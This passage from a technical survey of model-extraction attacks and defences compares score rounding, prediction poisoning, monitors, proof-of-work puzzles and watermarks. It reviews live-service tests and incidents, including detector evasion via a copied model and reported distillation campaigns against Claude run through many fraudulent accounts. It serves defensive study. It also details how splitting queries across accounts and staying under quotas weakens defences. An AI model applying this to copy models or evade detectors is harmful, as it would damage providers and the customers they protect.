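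*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested rounding the scores of image classifiers against attackers who sent 50,000 real photographs. For a classifier of 200 bird species, rounding to one decimal reduced the best copy's fidelity from 79.67% to 72.52%, and returning only the label reduced it to 57.59%. For CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, fidelity fell from 89.72% to 89.47% with rounding and to 88.12% with labels alone, so labels were almost as useful as scores at this budget.

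Withholding scores probably protects a two-class detector even less if the attacker can send that many queries. It helps more when the attacker can send only a few, because equation solving needs scores, and retraining on labels alone took about 20 times as many queries for simple linear models.

Withholding scores also makes the classifier less useful to honest clients. A security team with time to investigate only 50 alerts would want the 50 most certain ones, which it can't pick out from labels alone. Tang's team tested a related use of scores, recognising unfamiliar images by their low top score, and found that with only labels it worked no better than guessing.

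### Altering the scores

A provider can also return scores that are deliberately wrong but still highest for the right class. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a defence that chooses these scores to disrupt the surrogate's training. A surrogate learns by adjusting its parameters in the direction that brings its output closer to the target's answer, so the defence picks scores that turn this adjustment as far as possible from the direction the true scores would give.

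With two classes, the adjustment is a direction that depends only on the surrogate, multiplied by

surrogate's score − returned score

Suppose the surrogate gives a flow a 0.7 probability of being an attack and the target gives it 0.9. Training on the target's score would raise the surrogate's estimate, but if the service returns 0.6 instead, training lowers it. Both 0.6 and 0.9 mean "attack", so the customer still gets the correct label. The attacker does too, so altering the scores doesn't affect an attacker who ignores them.

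Orekondy and colleagues report that poisoning increased the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85, with minimal impact on honest users. A successor, *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), further distorts the surrogate's adjustments.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, send wrong predictions only when a query looks unlike the training data. They report that this reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

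These results look much weaker if the attacker knows about the defence. Someone who knows the rule for altering scores can apply it to many possible sets of scores, see which ones produce the answer they received, and average those. Tang and colleagues tried this and several other attacks. The table gives the highest fidelity that any of them achieved:

| Defence | Bird species | CIFAR-10 | Cost to honest clients |
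|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.67% | 89.72% | None |
| Rounding to one decimal | 72.52% | 89.47% | Less precise scores |
| Labels only | 57.59% | 88.12% | No scores |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.86% | 89.73% | False scores, slower answers |
| Adaptive misinformation | 79.70% | 89.56% | Accuracy down 1.0 and 1.3 points |
| ModelGuard-S | 59.27% | 87.14% | Altered scores |

Prediction poisoning worked against attackers who used the returned scores without trying to recover the true ones. It lowered the accuracy of their copies of the bird classifier from 71.28% to 49.90%, though returning only labels lowered it slightly more, to 49.10%. The averaging attack brought accuracy back to 71.16%, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers limited its search to values near the true scores, which a real attacker doesn't know. An older recovery method without this advantage still reached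 60.94%.

ModelGuard-S, the team's own defence, holds up better because many different sets of scores lead to the same answer. The service keeps a list of past answers for each class. If a new set of scores is within a distance ε of any answers on the list, the service returns the earliest of them. Otherwise it returns the true scores and adds them to the list.

For example, suppose a two-class detector may move each of its two scores by up to 0.1, so ε is 0.2. The first flow scores 0.93 for "attack", and the service returns 0.93. A second flow scores 0.86 and also gets 0.93. A third scores 0.82, which is more than 0.1 from 0.93, so the service adds 0.82 to its list. If the client resubmits the second flow, the service still returns 0.93, although 0.82 is closer. Switching to the closest answer would reveal that the second flow's true score lies between 0.83 and 0.875.

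This defence protects about as well as returning only labels, and it leaves honest clients with usable scores. But it can't do much better than returning only labels, because it never changes the top label. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the best fidelity by less than three points, and Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence that preserves the top label is effective with so few classes.

### Noise that grows as the copy improves

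Averaging the answers to repeated queries cancels random noise in scores, and taking a majority vote does the same for randomly flipped labels. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) used repetition to copy logistic regression models and small neural networks trained on tabular data. The copies agreed with their targets on over 80% of test records, even when the service rounded its scores to two decimals or used BDPL, an earlier defence that randomly flips labels near the decision boundary. By its formula, BDPL flips about 16% of the labels in that zone at the setting tested.

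Their own defence makes the noise depend on how much a client seems to have learned. A monitor measures how strongly each query and its answer correlate with the training data, subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed, and keeps a running total L. The provider sets a limit T on this total. Each answer then gets a "privacy budget" of

ε = √( p · (T − L) )

where p is a scaling constant and a smaller ε means more noise. By this formula, ε falls to half its starting value when L reaches 75% of the limit, and to a tenth at 99%. BDPL's flips approach a coin toss as ε approaches zero.

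With this defence, the copies' accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, however often the attacker repeated the queries. The service's own accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings.

The monitor also raised an alarm earlier than the one by Kesarwani's team. For a spam filter, both were set to raise an alarm at 60% extraction. The new monitor did so after about 800 queries, when the copy's fidelity was 70%, and the older one after about 1,700, when fidelity was 90%.

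As with the older monitor, an honest customer who sends a lot of typical traffic would probably get a high total and therefore receive noisy answers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence mainly slows the attack, and they leave colluding clients for future work.

### When the only answer is "attack" or "benign"

Most of these defences have no effect if a detector returns only hard labels. Rounding, prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-S do not change the most likely class, which is all a hard label reveals. The provider can then reveal less only by returning some wrong labels.

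Suppose a customer sends a million flows a day, of which the detector flags 10,000, and the provider flips 5% of labels at random. The customer misses 500 flows that the detector would have flagged and gets 49,500 false alerts, so more than four out of five alerts are false. A photo service might be able to tolerate 5% of its labels being wrong, but a security team would probably stop using a detector with this many false alerts.

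Wang and colleagues provide a way to compare this cost with the protection it buys. In their "model privacy" framework, the utility loss is the average difference between the true answers f(xᵢ) and the returned answers ỹᵢ that an honest client sees:

U = E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ ) ]

For labels, this is the share of wrong verdicts. The privacy level is the expected error of the copy, ℓ(f, f̂), when the attacker uses the best available method and the target is the hardest of its class to copy. The framework compares defences only at the same utility loss, much as one compares detectors at the same false-positive rate.

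For two-class linear detectors that return only labels, they prove how the copy's error depends on the number of queries n, ignoring constant factors:

| Defence | Share of wrong verdicts | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/n |
| Random flips, fewer than half | U | 1/n |
| Shifted decision boundary | U | U |

Randomly flipping some answers makes the service less accurate for customers. It can multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by a constant, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found, but beyond that factor it doesn't change the rate at which the copy improves. Shifting the decision boundary limits the copy's accuracy because the attacker learns the shifted boundary instead of the true one, but the copy is only about as wrong as the service itself.

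Even that protection disappears if the attacker wants to evade detection. The framework measures the distance between the copy and the provider's hidden model, but customers act on the verdicts the service returns. The intruder therefore needs to get past the shifted detector that produces those verdicts, and the copy reproduces that detector faithfully.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the shift for services that return scores, on a hate-speech detector, with 1,000 to 5,000 queries. The service adds a constant to the log-odds of whichever class is most common among the queries. The copies assigned nearly everything to that class. On an intrusion detector, the most common class is "benign". With a constant of 2, an attack score of 0.93 would become 0.64, but a score of 0.80 would become 0.35, and the customer would miss that intrusion.

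Adaptive misinformation can also change labels. In Tang's experiments, it lowered the accuracy of copies trained on labels alone from 49.10% to 27.27% for birds and from 83.51% to 80.30% for CIFAR-10. But it gives its wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs, so it would tend to fail customers on new kinds of attack, as would a filter that rejects improbable queries.

### Puzzles that cost computing time

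A service can leave its answers intact but require extra computation from the client. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that makes the client solve a puzzle before it can read the result. The service sends a string, and the client has to find an ending that makes the string's hash, a fixed-length number computed by scrambling the text, begin with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional bit doubles the work, while the service can check the solution with a single hash.

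To set the puzzle's difficulty, the provider trains 50 or 250 separate "teacher" models on its data and has them vote on each query. The more the teachers disagree, the more the answer reveals. The service adds up how much its answers have revealed to each client and compares this total with the total expected from an honest client after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle is proportional to 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference between the two totals, so it doubles each time x increases by about 93.

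The method works for hard labels, since the provider does all the measuring on its side. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 66.0% |
| Attacker, similar data | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 92.2% |
| Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 148 s | 6.6 hours | 64.2% |
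| Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 s | 24 hours | 88.7% |
| Data-free | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 88.0% |

The fidelity figures are the same with and without puzzles, because the answers don't change. Puzzles change only the time an attack takes, and only for attackers with unsuitable data. The most successful copy came from an attacker who had data like the target's and spent half a minute on puzzles. An intruder with access to ordinary network traffic might be in a similar position.

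The delays also matter less when the service has a rate limit. At 1,000 queries a day, the attacker who sent 30,000 queries would need 30 days anyway, and solving the puzzles would take a computer about 48 minutes a day. An attacker can also solve several puzzles at once.

Splitting queries across accounts weakens the defence further, because puzzle difficulty grows exponentially with each account's total. If one account is 1,000 units over the expected total, its puzzles take about 1,760 times the baseline. If ten accounts are each 100 units over, their puzzles take about 2.1 times the baseline. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but leave that for future work.

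Honest clients in these tests waited 3% to 23% longer. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the delay is about four milliseconds per query, which adds about an hour of computing a day for a customer with a million daily flows. However, the simulated honest clients sent only familiar data. During an unusual attack, the teachers' predictions might differ more often, which would delay the customer's verdicts.

### A defence against one attack may not stop another

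Wang's team got its strongest results when the defender knew which learning method the attacker would use, which a provider rarely knows. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well defences carry over from one attack to another. Its benchmark covers language models that return text, so its numbers don't apply to intrusion detectors, but the problem it documents could easily arise there too.

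Researchers compared three defences that rewrite the target's answers to make them less useful for training a copy, using 1,000 queries per attack. ADS reduced the copy's average test accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% when the attacker generated follow-up questions from earlier answers. It lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points when the attacker trained directly on answers to a fixed set of questions, and raised it by 0.6 points when the attacker trained the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. Another defence, DOGe, slightly improved the copy in the attack that used follow-up questions.

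Query monitors had the same problem. Two of the three caught every batch from the follow-up attack but at most 5% of batches from the fixed set of questions. A provider that tested only the follow-up attack would have thought its service was well protected.

### Watermarks

Watermarking gives the provider evidence after a theft. The provider trains the target to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs, or alters some answers as it sends them, and later checks whether a suspected copy behaves the same way. This doesn't prevent copying, and the provider needs access to the suspect model to run the check. An intruder planning to evade a detector would keep the copy secret and use it only to prepare attacks on the original, and Dziedzic and colleagues point out that watermarking offers no protection in either case.

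The evidence can also be unreliable. In the language-model benchmark, hidden signals often failed to carry over from the target's answers to the copy. One test gave practically the same result for a copy trained on unmarked answers as for one trained on marked answers. The result for the marked copy had seemed conclusive, with a probability of about 3 in 100 million of arising by chance.

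## Tests on live cloud services and reported incidents

The provider of a live service controls how many queries an attacker gets and what each answer contains, whereas researchers set both themselves in a laboratory. The provider may encode inputs in undocumented ways, cap the calls per day or close an account. Few researchers have copied a classifier under these conditions and published the number of queries. The AVHunter team copied 11 commercial antivirus products, but it ran them on its own computers, where no provider could monitor the queries.

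### Amazon and BigML in 2016

In the best-known live tests, Tramèr and colleagues used equation solving to copy models on Amazon's machine-learning service and path-finding to copy decision trees on BigML. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, through the same interface any client would use, and reported the results to the companies in February 2016. Every copy gave the same answers as its target on all the inputs they tried.

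| Service | Model | Queries | Time | Price | Queries for the same data locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, points in circles | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 | 3 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, iris flowers | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 | 15 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 | 650 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 | 109 |
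| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 s | Set by owner | 1,150 |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s | Set by owner | 4,013 |

Copying the digits model and both trees took exactly as many queries on the live service as in the team's local experiments, with only waiting time added. The other three models took 14 to 93 times as many because Amazon re-encoded their inputs. By default, the service sorted each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training examples, and the model received only the bin, not the value. With four bins, for example, if a quarter of the training flows lasted less than 0.2 seconds, durations of 0.05 and 0.15 seconds would give the model the same input.

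The team didn't know the bin boundaries, so it had to search each feature for the values at which the confidence score jumped. Those values also reveal something about the training data. In this example, they show that a quarter of the flows were shorter than 0.2 seconds.

Amazon's documentation did not specify other details, including how the service handled missing values. The team guessed these details and tested the guesses by trying to extract models. Amazon replaced missing values with zeros, which made the attack easier because the team could fill in one feature and solve for one unknown at a time.

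A copier would likewise need extra queries against an intrusion-detection service that accepts flow records and encodes them itself. But the most expensive Amazon copy took fewer than 1,500 queries and cost 15 cents, so hidden encoding looks like a weak defence for a simple model. The team owned the targets, so it is unknown whether a real owner would have noticed the copying.

Google has since shut down the Prediction API that the team reviewed. Amazon has stopped accepting new users for the service the team attacked, so a new customer couldn't repeat the Amazon tests.

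### A text classifier with 1,000 free calls a day

Tramèr's team could query as fast as the services answered. In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) targeted a classifier on DatumBox, an online text-analysis service that limited free users to 1,000 calls a day. The classifier labels a text as "subjective" or "objective". The researchers knew neither its training data nor its type of model, so their position was closer to a real attacker's than that of Tramèr's team.

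The team collected DatumBox's labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days at the free rate, and turned each tweet into counts of the 2,000 most common words. They trained a neural network on half of the tweets and tested it on the other half. It disagreed with DatumBox on 12.82% of the tweets that DatumBox labeled subjective and 12.88% of those it labeled objective. Both figures are probably a little too low, because the team had tuned the network to minimize the larger of the two on the same test tweets.

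Next, they tried active learning with far fewer queries. They started with 200 labels, 100 for training and 100 for testing. The first surrogate then scored up to 2,000 unlabelled tweets, and the team sent DatumBox only those it scored near the dividing line between the classes. For comparison, they trained another surrogate on the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

| Training labels | Disagreement on the worse class, chosen tweets | Same, random tweets | Total disagreements on 100 test tweets, chosen | Same, random |
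|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 33.8% | – | 33 |
| 324 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 28 | 31 |
| 679 | 24.3% | 30.8% | 24 | 30 |
| 1,107 | 19.2% | 31.1% | 19 | 31 |

The last two columns follow from the published percentages, which imply that DatumBox labelled 74 of the test tweets subjective and 26 objective. The improvement on the objective class from 30.8% to 19.2% is therefore a difference of three tweets, from eight disagreements to five. Across both classes, the gap between 19 and 31 disagreements is about twice its standard error. That is some evidence for active learning, but a test on another 100 tweets could easily give a much smaller gap.

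The random surrogate also performed suspiciously badly. Eleven times as many labels reduced its disagreements only from 33 to 31, although 5,000 random labels were enough to reach 13% disagreement in the larger experiment. Its network may have had unsuitable settings. The active learner wasn't very selective either, since it sent DatumBox 1,007 of the 2,000 tweets it scored. Choosing the better half of a pool would have to be remarkably effective to explain the whole gap.

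The best surrogate agreed with DatumBox on 81 of the 100 test tweets, but a copy that always answered "subjective" would have agreed on 74, so the figures for each class are more informative than overall agreement.

The attack also used more labels than the table shows, 1,207 in total, because the 100 test labels came from DatumBox too. That is two days' worth of free calls, compared with ten days' worth for the larger experiment.

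#### Inventing tweets to save calls

In a follow-up on the same classifier, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) added synthetic examples to try to reduce the number of calls further. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one (the generator) to produce examples and the other to tell them from real ones. Here the generator makes each example for a given label, so the attacker needs no query to label it, although DatumBox might have labelled it differently.

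A surrogate trained on 100 real tweets disagreed with DatumBox on 45.0% of 500 test tweets. Adding 100 synthetic examples reduced this to 27.4%, close to the 25.8% Shi's team got with 3,000 real tweets. More synthetic data didn't help, and with 300 examples disagreement rose to 31.8%. The team suggests that the harm from wrong labels eventually outweighs the benefit of extra examples.

Matching the results of 3,000 labels with 100 would be a 30-fold reduction, but the network trained on 100 real tweets was an exceptionally poor baseline. The percentages imply that DatumBox labeled 305 of the 500 test tweets subjective, so always answering "subjective" would have given 39% disagreement, less than that network's. In the 2018 study, a network trained on 100 labels disagreed on only 33 of 100 tweets. The synthetic examples may mostly have compensated for poor training.

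Each of the 500 test labels also took a call. Without those labels, the attacker wouldn't know that 100 synthetic examples work better than 300, so 600 calls is a fairer count than 100.

The two studies also got quite different results from ordinary training, with 13% disagreement after 5,000 labels in one and 26% after 3,000 in the other. The 2,000 extra labels are unlikely to have halved the disagreement on their own. The later study counted 1,000 words instead of 2,000 and used a smaller network, which probably explains much of the difference. An attacker's choices about features and training can apparently matter as much as several days of query quota.

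Even the better copy would be a poor substitute for an intrusion detector. If it disagreed with the target on 13% of each class, and the target flagged 10,000 of a million flows a day, the copy would raise about 129,000 alarms a day that the target wouldn't.

### What a quota has to allow

Shi and colleagues note that services set their limits over periods ranging from a second to a day. The choice of period can matter more than the number in the limit. A cap of one call a second sounds strict, but it allows 86,400 calls a day. Here is how long one account would need for some of the published query counts under three simple limits:

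| Copy | Queries | 1,000 a day | 1 a second | 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon income model | 1,485 | 2 days | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Antivirus product, Rigaki and Garcia | 4,000 | 4 days | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| DatumBox, including test labels | 10,000 | 10 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| Small neural network, labels only | 108,200 | 3.5 months | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Antivirus product, AVHunter | 8 million | 22 years | 3 months | 9 days |

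A per-second limit mainly protects the provider's servers from overload, and it would delay only the largest of these attacks by more than a couple of days. A daily limit of 1,000 queries causes a real delay, but DatumBox set that limit for free users of a text classifier. A company that classifies a million flows a day needs an average of almost 12 answers a second. A quota high enough for this company would let it, or anyone with its credentials, collect 4,000 labels in about six minutes.

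A provider could instead base each customer's quota on the size of that customer's network. This would slow an attacker with a small account, but not one inside a large customer's organization.

A quota also gives a monitor more time to detect an attack. Shi and colleagues point out that a provider may recognise an attack that lasts for days and block the client. They stayed within DatumBox's quota and didn't test whether DatumBox would recognise their attack and block them.

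### Two cases involving security products

Public catalogues of attacks on AI systems contain two cases that are closer to intrusion detection. Security researchers carried out both as exercises.

The first case involved Proofpoint Email Protection, which scores incoming emails to filter out spam and malicious messages. In 2019 it included these scores in the email headers, the technical information sent with each message. The code accompanying Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, contains sets of these scores and trains a copy of the scoring model on them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists Silent Break Security as the researchers' employer.

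According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, what the researchers learned from the copy helped them write malicious emails that received better scores and got past the live system. AVID uses "undetected" to describe those emails, not the copying. The official vulnerability entry, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. It does not give the number of emails or indicate whether Proofpoint noticed anyone collecting scores.

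The Proofpoint case is an exception to the rule that someone who only sends traffic past a detector can't see its verdicts. Proofpoint's system sent its scores out with the emails, so a cap on calls to a prediction interface would have made no difference. An intrusion detector could leak in the same way if its scores appeared in error pages, shared logs or automatic replies. The provider should then start by removing the scores, because monitoring queries to the prediction interface would miss the leak.

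The other case is in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* reproduces the record. A research team at Palo Alto Networks tested the company's own detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages that malware exchanges with its operators. The team built a stand-in for the detector from about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious web-traffic headers. The stand-in caught about 99% of malicious traffic, with a false-positive rate of around 0.01%. The team then altered malicious packets until the real detector classified them as benign with over 80% confidence.

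The stand-in learned from labelled traffic rather than from the target's answers, so this wasn't model extraction by the usual definition. The team queried the detector only when trying to evade it, and the record includes neither the number of those queries nor a fidelity figure. Without a fidelity figure, the successful evasion is only indirect evidence that the models were alike.

The attackers also had unusually good information. AVID's (2023) entry on the case quotes them as saying that their training data resembled the production model's. An outsider would have to guess what that data looked like. Still, the case supports the Kitsune experiment's finding that good data can replace queries entirely.

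### Alarms at the scale of millions of queries

The largest reported model-copying campaigns in 2026 targeted language models, not classifiers. Language models return long texts, and people copy them to reproduce skills such as programming, so the number of queries in these campaigns isn't a guide to how many it takes to copy an intrusion detector. The campaigns do provide evidence about accounts and alarms on a busy service.

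Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using answers from Anthropic's Claude models to train their own. In a letter reported by Reuters, Anthropic described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, AsiaOne, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

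Anthropic later published a much higher figure. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, it attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added together. The September publication also describes campaigns by other Chinese companies, and for some it gives enough detail to work out how much each account sent:

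| Campaign, as reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 45 days | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |

All of these averages are below DatumBox's free allowance of 1,000 calls a day. Some accounts may have sent far more than the average, but a per-account limit at that level would not necessarily have stopped any of the campaigns. It would be even less of an obstacle to copying a simple classifier, since 154 accounts sending 26 queries each could collect 4,000 labels in a day.

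The content of the queries may not have looked odd either. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. A monitor that looks for artificial queries would have trouble detecting these, just as it would with recordings of real network traffic.

Anthropic detected the campaigns partly through evidence outside the queries. It checks metadata for signs that accounts belong to the same proxy network and tries to trace them to one organisation, so it can act against the whole group at once. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction and can require suspicious users to verify their identity. An intrusion-detection provider is better placed to verify its users, since it usually has fewer customers and could check that each is a real company with a network to protect.

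Closing accounts had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in these groups also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct alarm about an account may not identify who is using it.

Detecting the copying in time would be harder for a small classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes catching a campaign by MiniMax while it was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. That was early for a campaign of over 13 million exchanges. But an alarm triggered after only 0.1% of that traffic, about 13,000 exchanges, would still come too late to stop someone who needed 4,000.

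According to Anthropic, a lab began one campaign by sending over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, and the lab based a larger attack on the few that worked. A provider that counts rejected requests across accounts could treat such a burst as an early warning, just as an operator can count flagged flows. Someone copying an intrusion detector with ordinary traffic would produce a much weaker signal.

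A company can also get a model's answers without querying it. SenseTime's training material included records of other people's exchanges with Claude, which it bought from data vendors. Intermediaries had collected these records by logging their users' traffic. Security firms that manage detection for many clients hold similar logs of network flows and verdicts, and anyone who bought or stole such a log could train a surrogate from it.

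These accounts all come from Anthropic, which made the accusations and is the only party with the full logs. It says it attributed the campaigns described in its September publication with high confidence. However, it gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many honest customers a provider would have to investigate or block to catch similar campaigns.

### Copies that leave no record

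An extraction becomes public only if the people responsible disclose it or the provider notices and reports it. The researchers behind the Proofpoint and Palo Alto cases disclosed them, and Anthropic reported the language-model campaigns. A criminal who copied an intrusion detector with a few thousand ordinary-looking queries would have no reason to disclose it, and the provider might not notice.

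The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common extraction is. If five cases are known, providers may have caught all of five attempts or 1% of 500. Known cases also tend to be large, since millions of queries are easier to notice than thousands, and this makes extraction appear to need more queries than it does.

Even a thorough investigation of a break-in could miss the copying. Investigators might find the malicious flow that the detector passed, but the surrogate the intruder tested it on would be on the intruder's own computer. The queries used to train the surrogate might be months old, and if the intruder sent them using a customer's stolen credentials, they might be mixed in with that customer's normal traffic.

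Catalogues can also make known cases hard to find. The National Vulnerability Database lists the Proofpoint case under "Incorrect Comparison", a general category of software weakness, so someone counting model extractions by category would miss it.
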